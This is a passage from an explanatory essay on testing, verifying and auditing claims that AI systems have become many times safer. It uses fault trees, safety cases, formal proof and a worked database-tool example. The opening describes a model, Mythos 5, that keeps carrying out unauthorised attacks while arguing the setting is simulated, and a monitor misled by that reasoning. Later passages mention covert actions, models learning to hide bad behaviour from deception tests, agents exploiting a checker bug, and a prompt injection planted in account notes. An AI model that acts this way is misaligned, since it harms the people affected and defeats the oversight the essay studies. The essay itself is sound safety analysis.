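But a model's statement that nothing is real is a weak reason to discount its bad behaviour. When Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to admit possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model says it has noticed the simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety when the model has noticed that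 it is in a simulation.

The incidents also happened without the protections of a finished product. Anthropic calculates that the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely. But one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst of them, because the model's mistaken argument that the setting was simulated, which had overcome its own restraint, also misled the monitor.

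Even a perfect result would prove little with so few runs. If a new model took no unauthorised action in 43 runs like AISI's, the rule of three would put its rate at 7% or less, about a third of Mythos 5's. A new model may also be worse than earlier ones. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

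Most tests leave out conditions that arise during long use. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that an agent can pass every short test and become unsafe over many sessions. For example, an agent with a permanent memory may store a false statement from one conversation and rely on it in later ones. They present an argument and measure no failure rates. Their argument is still a good reason to doubt a reduction factor measured in tests that begin with an empty memory, since errors that persist between sessions would hardly show up in those tests.

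### Safety scores and general capability

A model's safety score can also rise because the model has become more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability and found a close correlation on many of them. Similarly, the airline agent broke fewer rules after its upgrade to GPT-5, although nobody had added a guardrail.

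The airline's customers do benefit from such a gain. But if a company credits it to a new safety method, the measured improvement factor will shrink when someone compares the model with an equally capable one that lacks the method. The tests of anti-scheming training and of the 2025 filters largely avoid this problem because they compared a model with and without the safeguard.

Some kinds of safety, such as resistance to jailbreaks, depend much less on capability, so waiting for smarter models is not enough to achieve them. Davies found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance between models (R² = 0.097). FAR.AI likewise attributes the strength of the best safeguards it tested to more than a year of steady investment in defences.

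### What each factor measures

The largest reduction below comes from the comparison furthest from measuring harm. Only the Waymo figures are based on harm in ordinary use.

| System or safeguard | Factor | What it is a factor of | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, serious injuries | 19 (range 7 to 94) | Crashes per mile with a serious injury or death | Human drivers in the same areas |
| Waymo, all injuries | 5.6 (range 4.8 to 6.5) | Crashes per mile with any reported injury | The same drivers, adjusted for unreported crashes |
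| Anti-scheming training of o3 | About 32 | Covert actions in artificial tests | o3 before the training |
| Practical filters of Sharma and colleagues | At least 17 | Successful attacks in an automated test | The same model without the filters |
| Newer filters of Cunningham and colleagues | 3.7 (range 0.6 to 160) | Serious flaws found per attempt | The older type of filter |
| Best safeguards in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Over 240 | Estimated cost of finding a universal attack | The weakest of the four models |
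| Newer Claude models tested by Anthropic | About 2.7 | Runs with a severely harmful action in a simulated exercise | Claude Mythos 5 |

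## Can proof or risk analysis support what testing cannot show?

Nobody has measured a hundredfold fall in actual harm from an AI system, and for the rarest failures nobody could run enough tests to show one. Aircraft and nuclear engineers have long had the same problem. They support their safety claims partly by proving that a design has certain properties, calculating how its parts could fail together, and making a structured argument that the whole system is safe enough. These methods depend more on reasoning than on counting failures, and the chance of a mistake in the reasoning limits how large a safety gain anyone can claim.

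### What a proof covers

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, to show that a program behaves in a stated way for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. Max Tegmark describes a small example in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. His team took a neural network that had learnt to add numbers, used an automatic method to turn what it had learnt into Python code, and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers that never appeared in training.

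This works for tasks whose rules people can write down. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket using a method she discovered, but could not write one to recognise her mother the way she does. Verified code can therefore do less than the network it came from, which is an advantage if the aim is a narrow tool.

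Nobody can define "the dose the doctor meant" in mathematics, so nobody can prove that the hospital's prescription tool always reads it correctly from the doctor's handwriting. But engineers could prove that the software around the tool rejects any dose above a listed maximum and any prescription whose patient number doesn't match the name.

In the earlier example, decimal errors and patient mix-ups caused 19 of every 100 wrong doses. If proven checks stopped all of them, 81 would remain, and the tool would be only 1.2 times safer. A proof can support an unlimited safety factor only for the failures it covers.

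Proving things about a large neural network directly is harder still. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a US workshop report, says that formal verification scales badly and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because nobody can express them as a formula.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

A proof about a program's output doesn't show that nobody will get hurt, because the harm happens outside the program. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to extend proof to an AI system's effects on the world. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically what the system's actions would do, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

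Suppose an AI system controls the valves on a chemical tank. The world model describes how the pressure responds to each valve, and the specification sets a maximum pressure. The verifier must show that no command the system could give would raise the pressure above that maximum. The verifier can do this without understanding how the system works, as long as it can check what the system does.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in a million and 10,000 steps, that is about 99%, so the system could still break the rule in about 1% of tasks. The proof therefore guarantees about a 50-fold reduction compared with an unverified system that breaks the rule in half of such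 tasks, but no reduction compared with one that breaks it in one task in 100.

Specifications are easier to write for narrow tools. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with examples such as a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to formalise, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

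Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he argues, software would struggle to get accurate enough data about initial conditions. Agustín Martínez Suñé replies that the proposal doesn't promise a failure rate of zero, only one that people can quantify. That correction is fair, but a calculated limit on the failure rate is still unreliable if the model behind it is poor.

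Dalrymple and colleagues have two better answers. The first is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The second is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if its complicated plans work reliably, and if they do, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But this shows only that the AI system could have such a model, not that people could read it or a verifier could use it.

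In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the guarantees some people want about biology would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. On The Cognitive Revolution, David Dalrymple described a less demanding use of proof. Engineers might prove that an automated factory can make only protective masks, rather than that a genetic sequence is harmless. The masks would help in a pandemic whatever the virus was.

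*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the proposal, drew more objections. One reader thought it laughable to expect proofs of any important safety property, and said that the plan to monitor systems in use would be pointless if people really believed the guarantee. The objection to monitoring is mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring can reveal that the model no longer matches the world.

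Another reader asked how anyone could model human psychology well enough to prove that an AI system won't exploit it. The reader also asked what share of valuable work the plan would cover if it limited such systems to tasks with provably correct and unique answers.

Dalrymple has since described a hypothetical superintelligent AI system in a sealed environment, where it may only solve problems that have a single correct answer. If it had to design a mask, the specification might include 50 criteria in order of priority, so that only one design could be the best. The system would then have no freedom to hide a message or a trick in the design. Dalrymple guesses that tasks of this kind produce between 5% and 12% of GDP. So even if everything worked, about nine tenths of the economy would lack this protection.

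### What became of Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple tried to put these ideas into practice through a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

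In November 2025 the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI models. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that he would select none of the teams applying, because a dedicated team seemed much less valuable than when the programme began. The £18 million went to tools for writing and checking proofs instead.

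Dalrymple announced in April 2026 that he was leaving. He still thinks the approach is technically feasible, but it assumed that every country with enough computing power would agree to use AI safely. He gave up on that assumption after reports that China was trying to end its dependence on foreign chip-making technology, which he thinks makes an agreement to slow down impossible. He also says the tools would have needed to be ready by now to prevent the release of a dangerous superintelligence.

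Nora Ammann now leads the programme, which will run until the end of 2027. In May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* thesis set the more modest goal of helping society withstand the dangers of AI, beginning with cyberattacks. There is good evidence that proof can help against cyberattacks. In an earlier American military programme, verified software held up against sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a helicopter with a crew. One of ARIA's ideas is a verified firewall for power grids and water systems that now communicate over the internet.

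The programme has become more practical, but its results will provide less evidence about advanced AI. A verified firewall stops the attacks its specification covers, whether they come from people or machines, but it doesn't make the AI system on the other side any safer.

### Cheaper proofs and wrong specifications

Verified software used to be rare because proofs took experts so long to write, and the work grew quickly with the size of the program. By 2026 AI models could write long proofs, so verification takes much less expert time. People don't have to trust the model, because a computer can check its proof, and checking a proof is far easier than finding one. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. That code still has to be correct, since the agents at the simulated conference were able to exploit a bug in their checker.

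AI has not made it much easier to know whether the specification is right. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs get easier to produce, and wants new tools to help people examine them. If the hospital proves that its software never accepts a dose above the adult maximum, then starts using it on the children's ward, a child can still get a fatal dose even though the proof is correct.

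Experience in aviation suggests that most of the danger lies in the requirements and the work behind them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, attribute all software-related accidents of modern aircraft to these causes, and report that none resulted from a failure to check that the software met its requirements. Their worst example is the crashes of two Boeing 737s, whose designers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. Engineers had checked the software mainly by reading and testing it, with very little formal proof.

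In terms of the coverage formula, better proofs would have covered almost none of the risk from these accidents. Proof has more to contribute in AI, because learned systems often fail to do what their designers specified. But it can't replace finding out what could go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps and find only three of them in the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal. The missing steps include identifying hazards and checking that the safety requirements deal with them.

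### A small fault tree

Probabilistic risk assessment calculates the chance of an accident from the chances of the failures that could lead to it. Engineers often begin with a fault tree, which works backwards from the accident to its possible causes. Where several independent failures must happen together, they multiply the probabilities. Where any one of several events would be enough, they add the probabilities if these are small.

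Here is a tree for a patient receiving a wrong dose. The hospital's software checks each dose against a permitted range, and a nurse checks the dose and the patient's name. The numbers are invented.

| How it happens | Calculation | Wrong doses per million prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misreads the dose, and both the software and the nurse miss it | 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 | 10 |
| The tool picks the wrong patient, and the nurse misses it | 1/50,000 × 1/10 | 2 |
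| Either | 10 + 2 | 12 |

Without the checks there would be 1,020 wrong doses per million, so the checks reduce the risk by a factor of 85. That is close to a hundredfold reduction, but small changes to the tree can destroy most of it:

| Change to the tree | Wrong doses per million | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 85 |
| An update switches off the range check for one month a year, and nobody notices | 19.5 | 52 |
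| Nurses trust the range check, and miss half of the wrong doses it lets through | 52 | 20 |
| One prescription in 10,000 is out of date, and neither check looks for this | 112 | 10 |

The disabled check is what reliability engineers call a hidden failure. In its essay on reliability engineering, MIRI compares such failures to a flat spare tyre, which a driver may not discover until another tyre bursts. MIRI warns that training an AI model to pass tests for deception can turn evident failures into hidden ones, because the model may learn to conceal its bad behaviour instead of stopping it. A fault tree that relied on those tests would then include a low failure probability with little evidence behind it.

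The essay also points out that safety engineers usually have years or decades of data and detailed models of how an industrial process can go wrong, while AI companies have benchmarks, which give them much less to work with. A manufacturer can look up how often a type of pump has failed. If an AI guard misses one harmful action in ten, that rate applies only to the version and the set of actions tested, and it may change when the guard is updated or faces a new, clever attacker.

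Fault trees also need a complete list of the ways to fail, because any failure nobody has thought of counts as impossible. In the table, omitting out-of-date prescriptions turns a factor of 10 into one of 85. The hospital could discover that mistake by investigating every wrong dose for a few years. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with an agent that runs a company, and a catastrophe may happen before anyone has learnt from smaller accidents.

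Good theory can make a technology much safer. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade, a more than 60-fold reduction. Bridge builders achieved this with theories that predict when a beam will break, but AI engineers have no comparable theory for neural networks.

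For now, a fault tree is more useful for refuting a hundredfold claim than for supporting one. The claim is false if known failures alone add up to more than a hundredth of the old risk, but a lower total doesn't prove it true, because there may be failures nobody has found. Even rough calculations would be informative, but in 2025 MIRI's essay reported no known case of a major AI company publishing an estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions.

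### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can combine proofs, fault trees and test results. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, among the first to propose such cases, usually call them assurance cases.

Suppose the prescription tool's makers claim it gets fewer than one dose in 100,000 wrong, and their main evidence is 300,000 tests without a wrong dose. The test result implies the claim only if the test prescriptions resemble the hospital's, the answer key is correct, and the hospital has installed the version the makers tested. A safety case states each of these assumptions as a claim that needs its own evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the aim as getting "from something measured to something useful".

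They worry most about complacency and confirmation bias, since the people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. Their method therefore has reviewers attach "defeaters", specific reasons why part of the argument might be wrong. One defeater might be that the test set contains no prescriptions from night shifts. The makers have to refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

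Bloomfield and Rushby also prefer arguments that an accident is impossible to arguments that it is unlikely. A nuclear power station can't explode like an atomic bomb because its core doesn't contain enough of the right material, and that is much more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is very improbable. For an AI tool, the equivalent would be that it has no connection to the bank.

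A finished safety case should state both how safe the system is and how confident its authors are. Aircraft engineers might claim, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below one in a billion per hour. The 95% is their judgement of the whole argument, rather than a confidence bound calculated from a formula, and it means they expect one in twenty such arguments to be wrong.

One cautious way to estimate confidence in a case is to add up the doubts about its claims. If a case depends on ten claims, each held with 99% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%. By this method, 99% confidence in the whole case would require 99.9% confidence in every claim. Bloomfield and Rushby think that current methods of evaluating AI, such as random testing and having experts attack a model, provide very low confidence.

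### How much doubt a hundredfold claim can bear

These doubts limit how large a safety factor an analysis can support. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) considers a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, a figure that holds only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

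The same reasoning applies to a claim that a system is a hundred times safer. Let q be the probability that the argument for the claim is wrong, and suppose that in that case the risk hasn't fallen at all. The share of the old risk that remains is q + (1 − q)/100, so:

factor one may claim = 1 ÷ (q + (1 − q)/100)

| Chance that the argument is wrong | Factor one may claim |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 |
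| 1% | 50 |
| 5% | 17 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 5 |

Arguing for a larger safety gain hardly helps if the chance that the argument is wrong stays the same. If that chance is 5%, even a proof that a system is a million times safer supports only a 20-fold gain. The same limit applies to testing, because the assumptions behind a perfect test record can also be wrong.

The size of q is hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The share with serious flaws is presumably higher, since many flaws never lead to a retraction. Ord and colleagues also report that hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives depend on these calculations.

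Particle physics provides a closer comparison. Before an American particle collider opened, physicists calculated that it had less than a two in a billion chance per year of creating a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. It did turn out to be flawed, because the physicists had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, even though nobody would have been around to observe its destruction. Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom corrected this after the collider had been running for five years, and still found the risk tiny.

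*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests allowing for a one in 10 or one in 100 chance that the safety assessment of the larger collider at CERN is wrong. Those figures would reduce a claimed hundredfold safety gain to a factor of 9 or 50. AI systems are much less well understood than particle collisions, so a q of 1% would be optimistic for most arguments about them.

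An argument might also underestimate how safe the system is. But a claimed hundredfold reduction leaves only 1% of the original risk, so the actual risk can be lower than claimed by at most that 1%, while an error in the other direction can add back the 99% that was supposedly removed.

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their argument could also be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, and that a report's risk estimate of one in a billion can be taken at face value. The remaining 10% chance that the true risk is one in a million still raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

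### Independent arguments, partial failures and a few tests

A second argument can greatly reduce the doubt. If two arguments for a factor of 100 each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, there is only a 1% chance that both are wrong. The factor one can claim then rises from 9 to 50.

The safety study of CERN's collider gave three arguments that any black holes it made would not be dangerous. First, well-supported theories predict that they would evaporate. Second, if they didn't evaporate, the same physics suggests that they would keep their electric charge, and any danger from charged black holes would already be evident from those that cosmic rays make. Third, if they didn't keep their charge and were dangerous, the ones made by cosmic rays should have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues think the three arguments together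 are much stronger than any one alone, but still insufficient with the whole Earth at stake.

Arguments can share mistakes, just as safeguards can. A proof and a set of tests might both rely on the same wrong specification. If each argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a shared misunderstanding accounts for 2 of those 10 percentage points, both are wrong about 2.65% of the time. This lowers the factor from 50 to about 28.

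The formula may also be too pessimistic, because a safeguard can still reduce risk when the argument for it is flawed. If the risk would still fall tenfold when the argument is wrong, a 5% chance of error allows a factor of 69 instead of 17. But relying on a flawed argument can also leave people worse off than before. If a hospital stopped checking doses because it trusted such an argument, and the risk doubled as a result, the factor would be 9.

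A small number of tests can rule out the worst of these possibilities. Conservative Bayesian inference combines their results with an argument, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite a 2011 paper on it by Peter Bishop, Bloomfield and others. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly supply. The conservative version needs much less, such as 95% confidence that the tool gets no more than one dose in 100,000 wrong. It then assumes the least favourable probabilities that fit this statement and updates them with the test results.

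Suppose the old prescription tool got one dose in 1,000 wrong, and the new one passes 3,000 tests without a mistake. By themselves, the tests show with 95% confidence only that the new tool is no worse than the old one, but combined with the argument they support a much stronger claim. Even if the argument is wrong, the tool probably isn't terrible, because a terrible tool would have failed some of the tests. The least favourable possibility is that it gets about one dose in 3,000 wrong, which is often enough to matter but rare enough that the tool had a fair chance of passing every test.

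| Tests without a mistake | Factor one may claim, with 95% confidence in the argument |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 34 |
| 3,000 | 61 |
| 10,000 | 84 |

The figure for no tests assumes, as before, that a flawed argument means no reduction. All the factors compare average failure rates given what the hospital believes, so they are not confidence bounds. A factor of 61 is therefore a weaker claim than passing 300,000 tests would support. The hospital's confidence in the argument must also come from evidence other than these tests, or the hospital would count the same evidence twice.

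The tests help only with flaws they could reveal. If the makers misunderstood how doctors write a certain dose, and marked the answers according to the same misunderstanding, the tool would pass all 10,000 tests while getting that dose wrong every time. To catch this kind of error, the hospital would need an answer key from someone who had not worked on the tool.

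## How could one tool's hundredfold claim be tested from start to finish?

A convincing test needs other precautions besides an independent answer key. An invented example, with invented numbers throughout, shows how they fit together. A software company sells a narrow AI tool that changes its customers' databases. An office worker types a request, such as to correct a supplier's address, and the tool writes the database command and runs it. In 1 of 200 tasks, the tool makes a destructive change that nobody requested, such as deleting the supplier's old invoices. The company has built a new version and claims that the new version does this in only 1 of 20,000 tasks.

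### Deciding what counts as a failure

Before testing, the company defines a failure as any task in which the tool deletes or overwrites data that the request did not cover. It also distinguishes losses that a backup can repair from permanent ones, and publishes these definitions with the rest of the test plan.

If it waited until afterwards, it would be tempted to explain failures away. Suppose the new version destroys data in two test tasks. Someone will notice that one request was badly worded and that the other loss was easy to repair. Both excuses may be reasonable, but nobody looked for excuses when the old version failed, so accepting them would bias the comparison.

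Scientists call this precaution preregistration. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, gives it as an example of a concrete standard for deciding when to accept a claim. Many safety tests for AI agents don't have a definition to register. Hong and colleagues found that 61% of the 80 benchmarks they reviewed stated no safety or security requirements. Others gave only a goal, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word.

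### Measuring the old version

The baseline should be the version customers use now, with its usual safeguards on. The company can't rely on complaints to measure that version's failure rate, because some customers won't notice that data are missing. Kalra and Paddock met the same problem with human drivers, whose injuries often go unreported. So the company tests the old version separately and marks it in the same way as the new one.

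A smaller first test leaves the baseline less certain, which makes the second test longer. The table uses the method for uncertain baselines from the section on test numbers.

| Tasks given to the old version | Failures found | Tasks the new version must complete without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 380,000 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 70,000 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 62,000 |

If the baseline were known perfectly, the last column would be about 60,000. The company chooses to test the old version on 10,000 tasks and finds 50 failures, which confirms the rate of 1 in 200.

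Only 5 of the 50 failures are permanent losses, so if the new version completes 62,000 tasks without a failure, the result supports a hundredfold reduction in failures of all kinds but only about a 7.5-fold reduction in permanent losses. Showing a hundredfold reduction in permanent losses would take about 820,000 tasks.

### Making sure the tool still does the work

A version that refused 99 of every 100 requests, and handled the rest no more safely than before, would destroy data in 1 of 20,000 tasks, a hundredfold reduction. The company therefore has to measure how many tasks each version completes correctly, as Hong and colleagues did when they tested their guardrails. Suppose the old version completes 92%. The company decides in advance that the claim fails if the new version completes less than 91%.

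An overall completion rate can still hide selective refusals. If requests to merge duplicate records made up 1% of the work but caused most of the failures, refusing all of them would lower the rate by at most one percentage point. The company should also compare completion rates for each common kind of request.

### Matching the tests to real work

Suppose bulk changes, which alter thousands of records at once, make up 10% of customers' requests but only 1% of the test. A new version that passes all 62,000 test tasks has passed only 620 bulk ones. It might still fail about 1 in 200 bulk requests, and so about 1 in 2,000 of all customers' requests, which is ten times the claimed rate.

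A perfect record contains no failures to weight, so weighting the results by the real mix, as Wiesbrock does for cats and dogs, won't help. The company would have to adjust the confidence bound instead, because each bulk task in the test stands for ten times its share of the work. In the worst case, the 62,000 tasks provide only as much evidence as 6,200 would. It is simpler to test the real mix from the start.

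This is easy with two kinds of request, but real requests differ in many ways at once. Wiesbrock proposes using a "probabilistically extended ontology". Testers list a situation's possible features, estimate how common each one is, and describe how they depend on one another. Software then calculates how often each combination should occur and draws test cases in those proportions. His main example is a driverless train that has to detect obstacles on the track, where the features include the weather and the signals beside the line. For the database tool, they might include the kind of change, the number of records and how clearly the worker words the request.

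The company could also use such a model to tell customers where its claim applies. Wiesbrock suggests including the model in a system's requirements, so that the customer and the developer agree on the conditions. He contrasts it with a common software testing method in which engineers choose a small set of tests that covers many combinations of features. This method finds bugs efficiently, but it gives no valid failure rate unless the engineers also know how common the combinations are.

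The proportions will come from past requests, so they may be wrong for new customers. Even so, a narrow tool is much easier to describe than a general agent. Navaie accepts that the possible inputs to a highly capable general system are effectively unlimited, and that no finite set of tests can fully assure its safety.

### Running 62,000 tasks

The company now runs the new version on copies of real databases, using requests its engineers did not see while building it. At two minutes a task, a hundred computers would finish in less than a day. The tasks should look like ordinary work, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

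The test involves 62,000 databases, which is too many to check by hand. Ordinary software can compare each database before and after the task and list every change, but someone has to decide how to judge which changes the request called for. If the judging method missed half of the destructive changes, finding none would only support a claim that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. The testers can check the method by secretly planting 300 destructive changes among the results. If it finds all of them, it probably misses no more than 1% of changes like those.

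The company also fixes the number of tasks in advance, much as Wiesbrock uses the promised quality to calculate when a test may end. Otherwise the company could keep testing after a failure until the results looked good again. One failure in the 62,000 tasks would lower the reduction it could claim from a hundredfold to about 63-fold. Like the prescription tool, the new version has a good chance of passing only if it is much better than the company claims.

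### Letting people attack it

None of these tasks involves anyone trying to make the tool fail. A dishonest supplier might add a command to its own account notes, telling the tool to delete a competitor's records. The tool might obey the next time it reads those notes.

Hong and colleagues distinguish safety requirements, which concern accidents, from security requirements, which concern attacks. One rule can serve both purposes, but the tests have to be separate. Suppose the company added 1,000 attacks to its 62,000 ordinary tasks and 3 of the attacks worked. The combined failure rate would be 1 in 21,000, which seems to meet the claim, but an attacker could keep repeating any of the 3 that worked.

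The company could pay skilled outsiders to attack the tool for 500 hours and report how many working attacks they found and how long the first one took to find. It should publish these results next to the failure rate, without averaging the two. In Navaie's small pilot survey of AI alignment papers, only four of ten reported worst-case or adversarial results.

Hong and colleagues would ask whether the company can rule out the worst actions completely, even under attack. Ordinary code could block any command that deletes more than 100 records until a named employee approves it. The attackers should test that rule too, including by trying to get around it by deleting 100 records at a time.

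### Releasing it slowly

The copies of the databases may differ from the real ones in ways nobody noticed, so the company should release the new version in stages. For the first 2,000 real tasks, an employee approves each change before it takes effect. For the next 20,000, the tool works without approval, but only for customers who make hourly backups.

Before the release, the company also writes a stopping rule, under which it will halt the release if the tool makes four destructive changes within those 20,000 tasks. A tool that just meets the claim has about a 2% chance of triggering this rule, while one ten times worse has a 99% chance. Without the rule, managers who had already promised the new version to everyone might describe each failure as a special case.

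If the release is halted, it would be better to keep the new version than to return to the old one, and to have employees approve its changes again while the engineers investigate. Four failures in 20,000 tasks is a rate of 1 in 5,000, and the old version fails 25 times as often.

Near misses give an earlier warning. In the first stage, the company has to count every destructive change that an employee stops as a near miss against the tool. Otherwise the employees' care would make the tool look safer than it is. Later, the company should keep collecting reports of changes that a check blocked or a customer quickly reversed. American aviation's safety team likewise studied incidents as well as accidents. In AI, the US government has begun with incidents. In October 2026, its AI task force told AI companies to report them, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*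 (Stan, 2026).

Every update to the tool makes the old results less relevant. The AICPA, an accountants' association, and AIUC, a certification company, now offer an assessment that includes retesting AI agents every quarter (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The database company could retest more often, because its main test takes less than a day once the requests and the marking method exist.

### Having outsiders repeat the test

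Even a careful company may misunderstand its own tool. Outsiders should therefore draw a new set of tasks, write their own answer key and run both versions again. A tool that only just misses the claim has about a 5% chance of passing the first test by luck, and about a 0.25% chance of passing both. The repeat also makes it less likely that the argument behind the claim is wrong, as long as the outsiders don't copy the company's assumptions. Wiesbrock designed his process so that testers can work independently of the developers, without seeing inside the system, and still arrive at the quality figures the developers promised.

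Such checks seem to be rare in alignment research. None of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside group's attacks on its main claim. With so few papers, Navaie's 95% interval for the true share extends up to 27.8%. One person judged all ten papers, and a full study of at least 30, with two people judging each, was still under way. The measure also misses any check made after a paper appeared, since the paper could not have cited it.

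In nine of the ten papers, the researchers discussed limitations or remaining uncertainty in some depth, but a reader would still have had to take the main result on trust. For the database tool, an outside repeat costs little compared with the damage that a mistaken claim could do. The main expense is paying database experts to write a second answer key.

### Would the White House audits cover it?

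In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. This was one of their commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the US administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of precautions. Each company sets up controls that monitor its models, an internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved.

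The auditor's job is therefore to examine the controls, and nothing in the published commitments requires anyone to measure a failure rate. According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The database tool has permission to use the database, so its destructive changes might not count as unexpected access. An auditor could truthfully report that the company's controls work without learning how often the tool deletes invoices.

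The companies agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, but according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The commitments apply only to the six companies, so they would not cover a smaller firm that built its database tool on one of their models.

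Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, criticises the accord for not defining who may carry out an audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells this kind of service, so it would benefit from stricter rules. But her example is realistic. A firm might help design a company's controls, agree to examine only some of them and then write a favourable report, which customers could mistake for approval of the whole system.

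An audit could cover the hundredfold claim if the company included the claim in the audit's scope. The auditor would need the test plan, the raw results of every task, permission to run new tests and the freedom to publish a bad result. Desai would also have auditors disclose their business ties to the company before they start. The accord permits such an audit but does not require one.

### Putting the safer tool into a larger agent

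The tests so far cover only the tool. To show that safe narrow tools are a step towards safe advanced AI, engineers would also need evidence that the gain persists inside a larger system. They could run a substitution test, replacing the old tool in an agent with the new one, changing nothing else and counting the whole system's failures.

Suppose an agent handles a wholesaler's orders. It reads emails, agrees delivery dates, issues refunds and uses the database tool about four times per order. A failure is now any order in which the agent loses data or money, whatever the cause. The engineers run the agent with the old tool on 10,000 simulated orders and find 220 failures. They trace 200 of them to destructive changes by the tool, the number expected in 40,000 tasks at a rate of 1 in 200. The other 20 had causes unrelated to the tool, such as the agent refunding the wrong customer.

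Before the swap, the engineers write down a prediction. If the tool is as safe inside the agent as it was in its own tests, it will cause about 2 failures instead of 200. The other 20 failures will remain, so the total should fall from 220 to about 22, a tenfold reduction.

The engineers then run the same 10,000 orders with the new tool. They keep the agent's model, instructions and access the same, because if they upgraded the model at the same time, they couldn't tell which change had helped. They also check that the agent still completes as many orders, since an agent that gave up whenever the tool refused a request would look safer too.

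If the total were close to 22, the tool's safety would have carried over to this agent almost completely. The agent would be only ten times safer, but the engineers would know that nearly all of the remaining failures came from elsewhere and could address those next, which is how the stepping-stone argument is supposed to work.

Failures might instead fall much less, say to 130. The engineers would then have to find out what caused the 108 unexpected failures. The agent might be sending requests to the tool that no office worker would type, such as thousands of small deletions that are harmful only in combination. The engineers could then add such requests to the tool's tests. Or the agent might respond to a refusal by running its own commands on the database, in which case the engineers should remove its direct access. Either way, the tool's hundredfold figure would have been a poor guide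 to the agent's safety.

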